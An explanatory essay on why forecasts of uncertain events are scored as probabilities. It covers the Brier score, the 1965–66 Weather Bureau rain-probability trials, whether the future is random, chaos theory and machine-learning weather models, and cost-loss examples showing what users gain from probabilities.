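# Why forecasts of uncertain events are judged as probabilities rather than as single answers

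## Point forecasts, probability forecasts and how each is judged

A point forecast gives a single answer, either one outcome of an event or one value of a quantity, while a probability forecast assigns a probability to each possible outcome. American weather forecasters have published probabilities of rain for about sixty years, and forecasting tournaments now rely almost entirely on probabilities. Business planning and much academic work still use point forecasts.

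"It will rain tomorrow" is a point forecast. "The probability of rain tomorrow is 70%" is a probability forecast, and because there are only two outcomes, it also implies a 30% chance of a dry day. Tomorrow's maximum temperature has many possible values. A point forecast picks one, such as 23°C, while a probability forecast covers them all and is called a predictive distribution. A rough predictive distribution might give a 10% chance to a maximum below 20°C, 80% to one between 20°C and 26°C, and 10% to anything hotter. A more detailed one can be a formula, a set of quantiles (temperatures that the day has a stated chance of staying below) or a large collection of simulated values. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022), a guide to software for scoring forecasts, includes all three.

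Forecasters often give only part of the distribution. *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973) describes an experiment at the Denver office of the US National Weather Service in which forecasters expressed their uncertainty about temperature as a range. With one method, they adjusted the width of the range to fit a set probability, and with the other, they gave the probability for a range of fixed width.

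Terms vary by field, and meteorologists tend to call a point forecast "deterministic" or "categorical". A committee of the US National Academies illustrated the difference between point and probability forecasts with a hurricane, whose forecast track can appear on a map as a single line or as a cone of likely paths.

A reader can reduce "a 70% chance of rain" to "rain", but can't recover the probability from "rain" alone, because the forecaster may have had 51% or 99% in mind. A single number forecast for a quantity is also ambiguous, because it may be the most likely value or the average of the possible values, and the two can differ. If tomorrow has a 70% chance of no rain and a 30% chance of 10 millimetres, the most likely amount is zero and the average is 3 millimetres.

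### What judging a forecast involves

In October 1965 the US Weather Bureau, now the National Weather Service, began a six-month trial in which its staff recorded probabilities of rain. *Final Report on Precipitation Probability Test Programs* (Diemer, 1966) documents the trial in the western states, including the instructions for filling in the forms. The procedure included everything needed for a fair test of forecasts.

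"Rain" meant at least 0.01 inch of precipitation at the official gauge during a stated period, usually twelve hours. Reading the gauge settled each question, and a shower on the other side of town did not count. Forecasters at 26 local offices and six regional centres recorded their forecasts before the outcome, at set times of day, choosing one of thirteen permitted values from 0 to 100%. The outcome was then coded on the forms as 1 for rain and 0 for none.

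The score, now known as the Brier score, was the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain), so lower was better. A 20% forecast of rain scored 0.04 if the day stayed dry and 0.64 if it rained. A 2% forecast scored 0.0004 on a dry day and 0.9604 on a wet one.

A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, so the last step is to average the scores over many cases. Suppose one forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain on each of ten days, another gives 50%, and it rains on two of the days. The second forecaster scores better on each wet day (0.25 against 0.64), and the first scores better on each of the eight dry days (0.04 against 0.25). Over all ten days, the first forecaster, whose probability matched the frequency of rain, has the better average, 0.16 against 0.25.

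The Bureau then compared each office's forecasts with a baseline that always gave the local base rate, the frequency of rain at that place and season in past records. The local offices improved on this baseline by 21% on average for the first 36 hours, and by 6% between 36 and 72 hours ahead. Forecasters did better with low probabilities than with high ones, and when they gave 60%, 70% or 80% they usually overstated the chance of rain.

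Point forecasts go through the same steps with a different measure. For an event, the usual summary is accuracy, the share of cases in which the outcome the forecaster named occurred. For a quantity it is an average error. If the forecast was 23°C and the day reached 21°C, the absolute error is 2 and the squared error is 4. In general, with *n* forecasts *x* and the matching outcomes *y*, the summary is

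$$\bar{S} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S(x_i, y_i)$$

where *S* is whatever measure the judge has chosen. The same formula covers the Weather Bureau's trial if *x* is a probability and *y* is 1 or 0.

The first step, defining the question, is easy to underrate. Murphy and Winkler surveyed almost 700 Weather Service forecasters in the early 1970s, years after rain probabilities had become routine, and found that many often used their own definition instead of the official one. A test in St Louis showed a related confusion. Fourteen forecasters gave a probability of rain at each of five gauges and a probability of rain anywhere in the metropolitan area. The area probability can never be lower than the probability for any gauge, because rain at a gauge is rain in the area. In 59 of 770 cases it was lower, and in 685 it equalled the highest gauge probability, which would be right only if rain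 could not fall anywhere in the area without also falling at that gauge.

Even careful writers can misstate what a probability of rain means. Gill (2008), in *Communicating Forecast Uncertainty for Service Providers*, writes that most New Yorkers correctly understand a 30% forecast as a three-in-ten chance of rain "somewhere in the city". Under the American definition, 30% is the chance of rain at any given point in the forecast area.

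### How probabilities became the norm in some fields

Almost all of the early history comes from weather forecasting. In 1906 W. E. Cooke, the Government Astronomer of Western Australia, who ran its forecasting service, proposed attaching a number from 5 to 1 to each part of a forecast. According to Gill, a 5 meant near-certainty, a 4 meant the forecast would fail about once in ten times, and a 3 meant it would fail about four times in ten. A 2 meant "just possible, but not likely" and a 1 meant the barest possibility. For example, a bulletin might forecast fine weather across a district (5), with light showers on its far coast (2). Only the 4 and the 3 had stated failure rates, so only those forecasts could be checked properly, for example by counting whether about one in ten of the 4s failed.

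Cooke also scored his forecasts in the older way, claiming that over the years about 90% had been totally correct, 8 to 9% partly correct and the rest wrong. Hutchison (1980), in *William Ernest Cooke, first government astronomer*, points out that such a figure depends on how specific the forecasts were and how large a region they covered, so it is hard to interpret. A forecast of "mostly fine in the colony" is much easier to get right than one of "dry at this gauge until five o'clock".

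Cooke was not the first to forecast with probabilities. Murphy (1998), in *The early history of probability forecasts*, found that some forecasters had used odds and probabilities more than 200 years earlier. Wilks, in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, credits a 1920 paper by Hallenbeck with the first recognisably modern version, a numerical probability tied to a clearly defined event. In the mid-1950s the Weather Bureau and a private company, the Travelers Weather Service, experimented with rain probabilities for selected places.

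In June 1965 George Cressman, the Bureau's director of meteorological services, wrote to the regional directors to propose a national programme of probability forecasts. He argued that forecasts would continue to contain errors, that the public deserved to know how large those errors were likely to be, and that laymen found verification statistics hard to use. He thought probability was the most workable way to express the likely error. Ruth and Huntemann (2017) of the National Weather Service list three assumptions behind his proposal: that the science of the day could support such forecasts, that the probabilities would be reliable, and that the public could learn to use them after brief instruction.

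Histories usually date the programme to 1965, as both Murphy and Winkler and Wilks do. Documents closer to the event suggest that public forecasts began slightly later. Cressman's plan called for six months of forecasts "not for public release", and Diemer's trial ran until March 1966. NOAA, the Weather Service's parent agency, put the start in the spring of 1966 in *The Effect of Varying the Probability Threshold for Mentioning Precipitation* (1973). Most likely, the decision and first trials came in 1965, and the public first saw the numbers in 1966.

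Forecasters still made point forecasts in the worded part of the bulletin, where they mentioned rain only if its probability reached 30%. Murphy and Winkler reported that forecasters and the public had come to accept probability forecasts after early resistance, but every other element of the public forecast, including temperature, was still given as a single answer. The programme also produced evidence about probability forecasts, and according to *Probability forecasting in meteorology* (1984), no other field had such large sets of them that researchers had evaluated in detail.

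Other fields later adopted probability forecasts too. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) noted in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* that by then the Bank of England was issuing its inflation forecasts as predictive distributions, and financial risk managers were doing the same for the value of portfolios. The Makridakis competitions, a long-running series of contests between forecasting methods, invited probability forecasts alongside point forecasts in two recent rounds, the M4 and the M5 (*Forecast combinations*, 2022). In the 2010s, public websites such as Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, and tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, extended the practice to elections, wars and economic policy, where forecasters had mostly stated their predictions in words.

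### Where single answers remain the rule

Gneiting (2010) wrote in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that forecasts "ought to be probabilistic in nature", but conceded that many situations call for a single number because of decision making, market mechanisms, reporting requirements, communication or tradition. To measure how common the scoring of point forecasts was, he counted the articles in the 2008 volumes of twelve leading journals that summarised performance with an average error of the kind in the formula above.

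In the two specialist forecasting journals, 57 of 80 articles did so. In the four meteorology journals it was 109 of 600, in a field whose public forecasts had carried rain probabilities for four decades. Of the 208 such articles across all twelve journals, 177 used the squared error. For business, Gneiting drew together four surveys that had asked companies and other organisations which error measures they used:

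| Survey published | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 27% | 19% | 9% |
| 1995 | 10% | 25% | 52% |
| 2006 | 6% | 20% | 45% |
| 2007 | 9% | 36% | 44% |

The absolute percentage error is the size of the miss as a share of the actual value. Gneiting supposed that it suited firms because they mostly forecast sales, demand and costs, which are never negative. The surveys had different respondents, so comparing the columns is a poor way to judge change over time.

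These figures describe practice up to 2008. Gneiting counted error measures for point forecasts but did not count the articles or firms that scored probabilities. His figures therefore show that point forecasts were widespread, but not what share of all forecasting they made up.

Accounts from the 2020s suggest the same, though they are based on impressions rather than counts like Gneiting's. *Learning to forecast* (2022), which describes a university course built around a live forecasting contest, says that point forecasts still dominated much of applied statistics. In a conference talk, *The Probabilistic Shift*, Robette (2024) described companies as cautious about probability forecasts despite what he regarded as their proven value. Robette works for Vekia, a French software vendor, and had an interest in changing the companies' minds.

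*Learning to forecast* also reports that professional economists have had clearly more success with their point forecasts than with their probabilistic ones, which is awkward for advocates of probabilities. Stating a distribution is a separate skill, and a forecaster can estimate the central value well but misjudge how far the outcome may fall from it.

The usual case for probability forecasts is that forecasting reduces uncertainty without removing it. Many people go further and say that future events are random, so a single answer leaves out part of what a forecaster can know about them, but this claim may not be true and the case may not need it. It is also unclear what someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella gains from hearing "70%" instead of "rain". Probabilities are awkward to grade, because the day turns out either wet or dry. A score has to compare a number with a yes-or-no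 outcome, and it has to give forecasters no reason to report anything other than what they believe.

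## Whether future events are random, and whether the case for probabilities needs them to be

In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) introduced Prophet Arena, a test in which language models forecast the events behind live prediction-market contracts. They asked the models for probabilities instead of the single most likely outcome because they regard future events as "intrinsically random".

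Yang and colleagues compare forecasting with sorting pictures. Whether a picture contains a cat has a definite answer, so a program can give that answer and a judge can count how often the program is right. They argue that a future event has no definite answer yet, only a true probability of happening. A forecaster who names one outcome leaves that probability out, so the judge should ask for it. Yang and colleagues think this is also why platforms such as Metaculus and Good Judgment Open almost always collect probabilities. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, draw a similar contrast with mathematics. They write that a perfect system would solve every maths problem with complete confidence, whereas weather and market movements contain randomness that no system could remove.

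Statisticians usually argue for probabilities from the uncertainty that remains after forecasting, an argument that Gneiting and colleagues credit to a 1984 paper by the British statistician Philip Dawid. *Making and Evaluating Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2013) gives "The future being uncertain" as its only reason. Unlike an argument from randomness, this one also applies when something is uncertain to the forecaster but not random in itself. If randomness were the reason for giving probabilities, forecasters would have to establish that an event was random before they could give it a probability.

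### Chance in the event and ignorance in the forecaster

Uncertainty about an event can have two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the event itself, and further study can't reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the forecaster knows, and more information reduces it. Future events are intrinsically random if some of the uncertainty about them is aleatoric.

The statistician David Spiegelhalter uses a coin toss to show how easily aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness, becomes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. In an essay first published in *Nature* in December 2024 and reprinted in *Scientific American* as *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*, he describes asking people for the probability of heads before a toss, and they happily say 50–50. He then tosses the coin, looks at it, covers it and asks again. Most people hesitate,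 then grudgingly repeat their answer. The coin has landed and nothing random is left, so the uncertainty is now epistemic, but the probability they give is still one half.

Even before a coin is tossed, the uncertainty about how it will land may come from missing knowledge. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the face better than chance, so uncertainty from randomness and uncertainty from missing knowledge are distinct only within a chosen model of the event. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) likewise treats the boundary as the analyst's decision about where to stop refining. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) adds that researchers have given the two terms more meanings than two categories can cover. If so, "intrinsically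 random" describes how someone has chosen to model an event, and another model could treat the same event as unknown.

Determinism is the view that the present state of the world and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens later, so no ordinary event would be random. The usual counterexample is quantum physics, whose mathematics allows events without causes to happen with fixed probabilities, but Spiegelhalter thinks this has a negligible influence at everyday scale. He declines to say whether the rest of the world is deterministic. A forecaster can decline too, because probabilities are useful even when the outcome is already fixed. For example, a pseudorandom number generator is a formula, and anyone who has the formula and its starting number can compute every later digit. But the digits pass statistical tests of randomness, and a person without the starting number can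 do no better than give each digit a one-in-ten chance.

Many practical questions are about matters that are already fixed. Suppose the polls have closed in a two-candidate election with 100,000 ballots, and officials have counted 60,000 of them, 31,000 for Adams and 29,000 for Baker. Baker now needs just over 52.5% of the other 40,000. A forecaster who knows only these totals might think Adams is more likely to win, while one who knows that the uncounted ballots come from Baker's strongest districts might think the opposite. Both have good reason to give probabilities, even though every ballot is already marked and the result is no longer random. Under the argument from randomness, this question would be in the same category as the picture of the cat.

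Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, quotes Barack Obama on the raid in which American troops killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan. Obama told an interviewer afterwards that the decision to send them had been "still a 55/45 situation", because nobody could say definitively that bin Laden was there. Bin Laden was either in the compound or somewhere else, and the 55% measured how strong the intelligence was.

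### Chaos and the limits of weather forecasting

The equations that forecasters use to simulate weather are deterministic, even though weather looks like the best candidate for real randomness. The same starting state always produces the same forecast. In the early 1960s, Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, discovered why this helps forecasters less than one would expect. According to Science News' *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years*, he re-entered numbers from a printout that had shortened them, so that .506127 had become .506, and the new forecast differed dramatically from the old one. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic nonperiodic flow*, then showed that equations with no random element can turn slightly different starting states into considerably different ones, a property now known as chaos.

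Real measurements always have small errors, so many starting states fit them equally well. Lorenz (1975) noted that if observations can't identify the true starting state, there is no basis for saying which later state will follow. Judd and Smith (2001), in *Indistinguishable States I*, made the same point mathematically for a forecaster with a perfect model of a deterministic system and an infinite record of past observations. This forecaster could make perfect forecasts for all time if they knew the true state. But if the observations contain noise, a set of states remains that no observer can tell from the true one. Judd and Smith concluded that an accurate forecast has to rest on a probability distribution over that set, even though nothing in the system is random.

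It also matters how much better measurements would help. If errors double every *d* days, a forecast that starts with error *e* stays useful until the error reaches some limit *E*, after

$$T = d \, \log_2\!\left(\frac{E}{e}\right)$$

days. Halving the starting error always adds *d* days, so forecasters could in principle see as far ahead as they liked by measuring more finely. Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, proposed that the atmosphere might be worse than this, because errors in its smallest motions grow fastest. Each halving would then buy less time than the one before. If the first bought two days, the second one day, the third half a day and so on, all the halvings together could never add more than four days. Lorenz described such systems as "observationally indistinguishable from indeterministic systems". *The real butterfly effect*,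 a review of the historical evidence, finds that he used his famous phrase for this absolute barrier and not for ordinary sensitivity to starting conditions.

For decades meteorologists put the limit of weather forecasting at about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) challenges that figure using GraphCast, a machine-learning model trained on past weather. Vonich and Hakim ran the model from 732 starting times in 2020, compared each forecast with the weather that followed, and repeatedly adjusted the starting state to reduce the error. This cut the error at ten days by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. In a smaller set that they adjusted over 32 days, the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days and were accurate enough for practical use for about 27. The adjustments were on average about as large as the normal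 error in estimates of the atmosphere's state, so observations alone could hardly have ruled out the better starting points.

Taken at face value, the result means that much of what looked like chance beyond two weeks came from not knowing the starting state accurately. However, Vonich and Hakim found the better starting states by using the weather they were trying to forecast, and they have no way to find them in time to make a forecast. The adjusted starting states also helped another machine-learning model less, reducing error after four days by 21% in Pangu-Weather compared with 62% in GraphCast.

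Vonich and Hakim's own follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), weakens the result further. They kept the original starting state for each of 36 dates and adjusted a small part of GraphCast instead. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, against 79% from adjusting the starting state. Changing 1,536 numbers, about 0.004% of those the model learned in training, cut the error at day ten by 71%. Such changes add no knowledge of the air on the starting date. When they fitted a separate change for every forecast day, the reduction reached 87%, but with so much freedom the method may have fitted one particular run of weather. They now say they are less sure that the 30-day result shows a longer limit. Some of the gain from adjusting the starting state does seem to reflect real knowledge of the atmosphere, because when they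 kept only the adjustments that helped both models, Pangu-Weather's forecasts improved by 21% instead of 14%.

Researchers also dispute whether machine-learning models are a fair test of the barrier. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that such models forecast well but lack the rapid growth of tiny errors seen in physics-based simulations. They traced both traits to training data that leave out small, fast motions. A version of Pangu-Weather that advances 24 hours at a time was skilful for 9.3 days, while one that advances one hour at a time showed something closer to the butterfly effect but was skilful for only 2.0 days. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that four recent models also reproduced the early growth of very small errors poorly. Vonich and Hakim had suggested instead that small errors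 may affect large weather systems only weakly, in which case the models lack little that matters.

Scientists do not yet know how much of the uncertainty about the weather three weeks ahead could be removed with better knowledge. Whatever the answer, a forecaster today lacks that knowledge and so has the same reason to give a probability.

### Probability relative to information

The case for probabilities therefore needs only a weaker premise, that the forecaster lacks the information that would settle the question. This is true of a radioactive atom, next month's weather, an uncounted ballot and a covered coin, and nobody has to decide which of them are truly random. It also implies that a probability depends on both the event and the information available, so two people with different information can give different probabilities for the same event without either being wrong.

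For example, in a best-of-three series between equal teams, each team has a 0.5 chance of winning each game, whatever happened before. Team A can win the series by winning the first two games (probability 0.25) or by losing one of them and winning the third (0.125 for each order), so its chance at the start is 0.5. If A wins the first game, it loses the series only by losing the next two, which has a probability of 0.25, so its chance rises to 0.75. If A loses the first game, its chance drops to 0.25.

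Suppose the teams played the whole series last night and three friends are about to watch the recording. One has heard nothing and gives A a 0.5 chance. Another has heard that A won the first game and says 0.75. The third has seen the final score and says 1 or 0. The finished series can't have three different chances of ending in A's favour, but each friend's forecast is right given what that friend knows. Over many such series, A would win about half overall and about three quarters of those in which it won the first game, which matches the forecasts of the two uncertain friends.

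The numbers also fit together. Before the first game, A is equally likely to be heading for 0.75 or for 0.25, and

$$0.5 \times 0.75 + 0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.5$$

Dawid explains that, in general, if a better-informed person began with the same beliefs as you, your probability should equal the average of the probabilities they might give, weighted by how likely you think each one is. Merely knowing that such a person exists is therefore no reason to change your number, even if they already know the answer.

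Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 cases to compare forecasters who differ only in their information. In each case a random number stood for the current state of the atmosphere, and the outcome was drawn from a bell curve centred on that number, with a standard deviation of 1. An "ideal" forecaster knew the state and gave exactly that curve. A "climatological" forecaster did not know it and always gave the same wider curve, centred on the long-run average, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. Both forecasters' probabilities matched how often outcomes occurred. About a tenth of outcomes, for example, fell below each forecaster's 10% mark. The ideal forecaster could give a narrower range because it had more information. The simulation gives every outcome a true distribution, but Gneiting and colleagues note that in practice this distribution is hypothetical, and that a judge has only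 the forecasts and the outcomes.

If some events involve irreducible chance, even a perfectly informed forecaster will have an expected score above zero. This affects how to interpret scores, but it does not change the reason for giving probabilities.

### How different pictures are

If the case for probabilities depends on limited information, forecasting differs from sorting pictures only in degree. A blurred photograph taken at dusk may show a cat or a fox. The animal was definitely one thing or another, but someone with only the photograph can't be sure which, and "70% cat" is more informative than "cat". A doctor reading an unclear scan is in the same position. Some future events, meanwhile, are practically certain. Astronomers know when the next solar eclipse will begin, so people don't ask them for a probability.

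Yang and colleagues concede in a footnote that some image classifiers also compute probabilities. They argue that these probabilities serve the classifier's design and are usually turned into a single label at the end, whereas a forecaster has to report them. That describes a common practice, but people have also wanted trustworthy probabilities from image classifiers for their own sake. Dai and colleagues cite work going back to the 1980s and 1990s on checking and correcting the probabilities that classifiers produce.

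Labeling pictures and forecasting do differ in practice. Most pictures in a standard test are clear, so a single label loses little information, and a judge can usually check it at once. Most questions on a forecasting platform are open, and nobody can look up the answers until the questions resolve. These are good reasons to insist more on probabilities in forecasting, and neither depends on events being intrinsically random.

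### Events that happen only once

A critic might accept all of this for coins and rain and still object to assigning a probability to an election result. On the frequency view, a 30% chance means that an event occurs in 30% of a long run of trials under identical conditions. The next American presidential election will happen once, under conditions that will never recur, so on this view the claim that a candidate has a 30% chance of winning it can't be true or false.

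In the best-known alternative, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti treated a probability as one person's degree of belief. Your probability of rain is 40% if you regard 40 cents as the fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and such a price makes as much sense for a single election as for a thousand coin tosses. De Finetti opened his main book on the subject by stating that probability does not exist. Costa (2026) argues in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “Probability Does Not Exist”* that he was denying only that probability is an objective property of the world, and complains that readers keep taking the statement as a denial of probability itself.

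Spiegelhalter largely agrees. He writes that a temperature forecast can be compared with a thermometer reading, but there is no "probability-ometer" to check a 70% chance of rain. He allows exceptions for roulette wheels, shuffled cards, large collections of gas molecules and the inheritance of genes, where stable frequencies make it reasonable to speak of "the" probability. In other cases he regards probabilities as judgments. Outcomes can still show that someone is a poor judge of probability, for example if they claim to be 99.9% sure they can fly off a roof.

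Finding a group to which a single case belongs doesn't give that case one objective probability, because it belongs to many groups with different rates. Dawid considers the risk that a man called Sam will die within a year. Insurers can look up the death rate among people of Sam's age and sex, or among those who also share his smoking and drinking habits, and each group gives a different number. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, stresses that valid methods in medicine can likewise give very different risks for the same patient. Adding more detail doesn't settle the matter, because the group eventually shrinks to Sam alone, who will either die or survive.

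Dawid's own solution is to start with a forecaster's probabilities for a long series of individual events, which may be of different kinds, and ask what the outcomes can show about them. Suppose the forecaster's average probability of rain is 60% on days that follow two rainy days in a row, but it rains on 80% of those days. Then the forecaster has misused available information. A very strict judge could apply the same kind of test to every set of days that anyone could pick out in advance from the forecaster's own information. Dawid proved that if two forecasters work from the same information and both pass all of these tests, the difference between their probabilities must shrink towards zero as the series goes on.

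The proof ties single-case probabilities to outcomes without assuming that true probabilities exist. But it applies only to an endless series, a set of forecasts that passes every test may not exist, and Dawid notes that the right values are typically impossible to compute. The right values also depend on the forecaster's information. For an actual election, the proof is a reason to think that some probabilities are better than others, but it gives no way to find the best one.

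Spiegelhalter gives a more practical answer in a definition he calls probably his favourite, which he draws from a wartime paper by the mathematician Alan Turing. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain expects that, of all the events they give a 70% chance, 70% will happen. An election happens once, but a forecaster may say "70%" hundreds of times about elections, court cases and football matches, and anyone judging the forecasts can count how often those events happened.

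De Finetti also explained why it does little harm to talk as if objective chances existed. Suppose you think the order of a coin's results is irrelevant, and so would give heads-heads-tails the same probability as tails-heads-heads. His theorem shows that, for a long series, you must then behave as if the coin had a fixed but unknown chance of heads, which you learn about as you watch. After 75 heads in 100 tosses, you might reasonably put the next toss near 75%. When a forecaster is willing to treat a set of cases as interchangeable, the "true chance" in Yang and colleagues' argument can be understood as a convenient summary of the forecaster's judgments. Elections are often hard to treat this way, because forecasters know too much about what makes each one different.

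### Futures too open for numbers

The British economists John Kay and Mervyn King raise a different objection in their book *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). They accept probabilities for games of chance and for stable processes with long records. But they argue that in much of business, politics and economic policy, nobody can list the possible outcomes in advance, and that giving them probabilities suggests knowledge nobody has.

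*The frame problem in quantitative practice* describes a related, third kind of uncertainty, which it calls ontological. The analyst is unsure whether the categories in the question fit the problem at all. An economist in 1985 could have given a careful predictive distribution for typewriter sales in 2005 without noticing that the more important question was what would replace typewriters.

A forecaster can put a probability on a well-defined event without listing the ways it could happen. Someone forecasting whether a government will fall this year doesn't have to foresee the scandal that brings it down. Governments have often fallen for reasons that nobody predicted, and the base rate includes those cases. A forecaster who leaves out the number is still judging how likely the event is. Spiegelhalter recalls that in 1961 American military chiefs gave a planned invasion of Cuba a 30% chance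 of success. The report that reached President Kennedy called it "a fair chance", and the invasion failed.

Some theorists prefer a compromise called imprecise probability, in which a forecaster with little to go on gives a range such as 30% to 50%. A forecaster betting on this range would pay up to 30 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens, sell one for 50 cents or more, and refuse to trade in between. The range honestly reflects thin evidence, but it is hard to judge. If the event happens, the Brier score is 0.49 at the lower end and 0.25 at the upper end. A rival who said 40% scores 0.36, and there is no obvious way to tell which forecaster did better.

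Dai and colleagues keep the single probability and add a measure of how firm it is. Their program, which corrects forecasts made by language models, produces a distribution over the possible values of the probability. Two forecasters may both say 60%, one as firmly as if they had seen 3 successes in 5 earlier cases and the other as if they had seen 30 in 50. One more success would move the first to 67% and the second only to 61%. The yes-or-no outcome can't show which forecaster described the evidence better, because both receive the same score for 60%. Dai and colleagues therefore trained the program on the spread of human forecasts as well as on outcomes. In tests on questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, a prediction market, the width of its distribution predicted errors better than the language models' stated confidence did, so vagueness about a probability can be useful information.

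Kay and King's objection applies at least as strongly to point forecasts. Someone who can't say whether the chance of a war is 20% or 60% has no good basis for predicting that there will be no war. At its strongest, the objection is a reason not to forecast some questions at all. Forecasting platforms can score only questions with a rule for deciding the outcome, so a good record on those questions is weak evidence that anyone could have put useful probabilities on the others.

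## What a user can do with a probability and not with a single answer

A forecaster who lacks information has good reason to state a probability, but a user might do just as well with "no rain" as with "30%". The cost-loss model is the usual way to test this. It compares what users would spend if they acted on different forecasts.

### The cost-loss model

The user has to decide in advance whether to protect against an event. Protection costs *C* whether or not the event happens. Without protection, the user loses *L* if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the event has probability *p*, protecting costs *C* for certain and going without costs *pL* on average. Protection is therefore cheaper when

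$$pL > C, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C}{L}$$

The ratio *C/L* is the user's threshold. It depends on circumstances the forecaster usually doesn't know, while *p* depends on information the user usually doesn't have.

Suppose the chance of rain tomorrow is 30%, and three users would each lose 100 if rain caught them unprotected. A market trader can cover the stall for 10, a house painter can rearrange the day's work for 40, and a couple planning a garden wedding can hire a marquee for 70. On average, protection is worthwhile for the trader if the chance of rain is above 10%, for the painter if it is above 40%, and for the couple if it is above 70%.

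A point forecast would name the more likely outcome, "no rain". All three would then go without protection, and each would face an expected loss of 30, or 90 in total. If the forecast were "rain", all three would pay for protection, at a total cost of 120. If they hear "30%" instead, the trader spends 10 on a cover, the painter and the couple still take the risk, and the total expected cost is 70. No single answer can achieve this, because the trader needs to hear "rain" and the other two need to hear "no rain".

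Brown (2002), in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, points out that a yes-or-no forecast is in effect a probability forecast limited to the values 0 and 1. A user who takes "no rain" to mean a zero chance of rain will never pay for protection, however cheap it is, and any other user has to guess the probability.

### The same users over many days

The trader's gain on one day could be a quirk of the numbers, so this example follows the three users over 100 days. A forecaster gives a 5% chance of rain on 40 days, 30% on 30 days, 60% on 20 days and 90% on 10 days. It rains as often as these probabilities imply, on 2, 9, 12 and 9 days, or 32 in all. A point forecaster with the same information says "rain" on the 30 days when the chance is above 50%. The table gives each user's total expense.

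| User (cost of protection) | Knows only the base rate | Follows "rain" or "no rain" | Uses the probability | Knows the outcome in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trader (10) | 1,000 | 1,400 | 800 | 320 |
| Painter (40) | 3,200 | 2,300 | 2,300 | 1,280 |
| Couple (70) | 3,200 | 3,200 | 3,000 | 2,240 |

Users who know only the base rate of 32% each do the same thing every day. The trader always takes precautions, and the painter and the couple never do. The trader does worse with the point forecast than with the base rate, because following the forecast leaves the stall uncovered on 11 wet days. The painter loses nothing by hearing only "rain" or "no rain", since the painter's 40% threshold and the forecast's 50% cutoff divide these days in the same way. The couple gain a little from the probability but nothing from the point forecast.

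Forecasters often summarise such results as a share of the possible saving:

$$V = \frac{E_{\text{base}} - E}{E_{\text{base}} - E_{\text{perfect}}}$$

Here *E* is the user's expense with the forecast, *E*<sub>base</sub> the expense with only the base rate, and *E*<sub>perfect</sub> the expense with perfect foresight. For the trader, *V* is −59% with the point forecast and 29% with the probability. For the painter it is 47% with both, and for the couple it is 0% with the point forecast and 21% with the probability.

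A yes-or-no forecast helps only users whose thresholds lie between how often it rains after a forecast of "no rain" (here 11 days in 70, or 16%) and how often it rains after a forecast of "rain" (21 days in 30, or 70%). *Probabilistic Solar Wind Forecasting Using Large Ensembles of Near‐Sun Conditions* includes a similar calculation for the solar wind, the stream of charged particles from the Sun that can disrupt satellites. There, the single-answer forecast matched or beat the base rate only for users with thresholds from 0.2 to 0.6. When protection was cheaper, it was better always to act, and when it was more expensive, never to act.

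The point forecaster could help the trader by saying "rain" whenever the chance is 30% or more. The trader's expense would fall to 800, the same as with the probability, but the painter's would rise from 2,300 to 2,600 and the couple's from 3,200 to 4,400. Brown quotes Murphy's 1993 claim that ignoring uncertainty generally causes the largest possible loss of quality and value. The painter's case shows that the loss depends on the user and can be zero, but a forecaster who serves many people can't assume they are all like the painter. The Brier score is closely related to the average expense of users whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

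The model assumes that protection works completely and that users care only about their average expense. A trader who would be bankrupted by a loss of 100 might sensibly buy protection even when the probability is below *C/L*, but would still need to know the probability. The model also assumes that the probabilities can be trusted and that people will buy protection whenever the probability exceeds *C/L*.

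### Whether people decide better with probabilities

*Uncertain About Uncertainty* describes an experiment in which participants managed a virtual budget for treating icy roads. They read a forecast of the night's lowest temperature and chose whether to pay for salt. If they didn't and the road froze, they lost money. Some saw only a single temperature, while others saw the probability that it would drop below freezing. Those who saw the probability made better decisions and trusted the forecast more.

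Raftery's *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) reviews a series of experiments by the psychologist Susan Joslyn and her colleagues. When costs and losses were both in money, participants made better decisions with probabilities than without them, though still not the best possible ones. The experimenters also tried telling people the best decision, as calculated from the cost-loss arithmetic, but people followed this advice only if they also saw the probabilities.

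That result matters if a forecaster considers learning each user's threshold and telling them what to do instead of giving a probability. This would save users the arithmetic, but they may ignore advice when they can't see the reasons for it.

Another of Joslyn's studies found that people who receive a point forecast already have expectations about how far it may be wrong, and in which direction. Raftery reports that these expected biases were largely unjustified, and worries that they might lead people to discount warnings of extreme weather. The user of a point forecast therefore often relies on a probability they made up.

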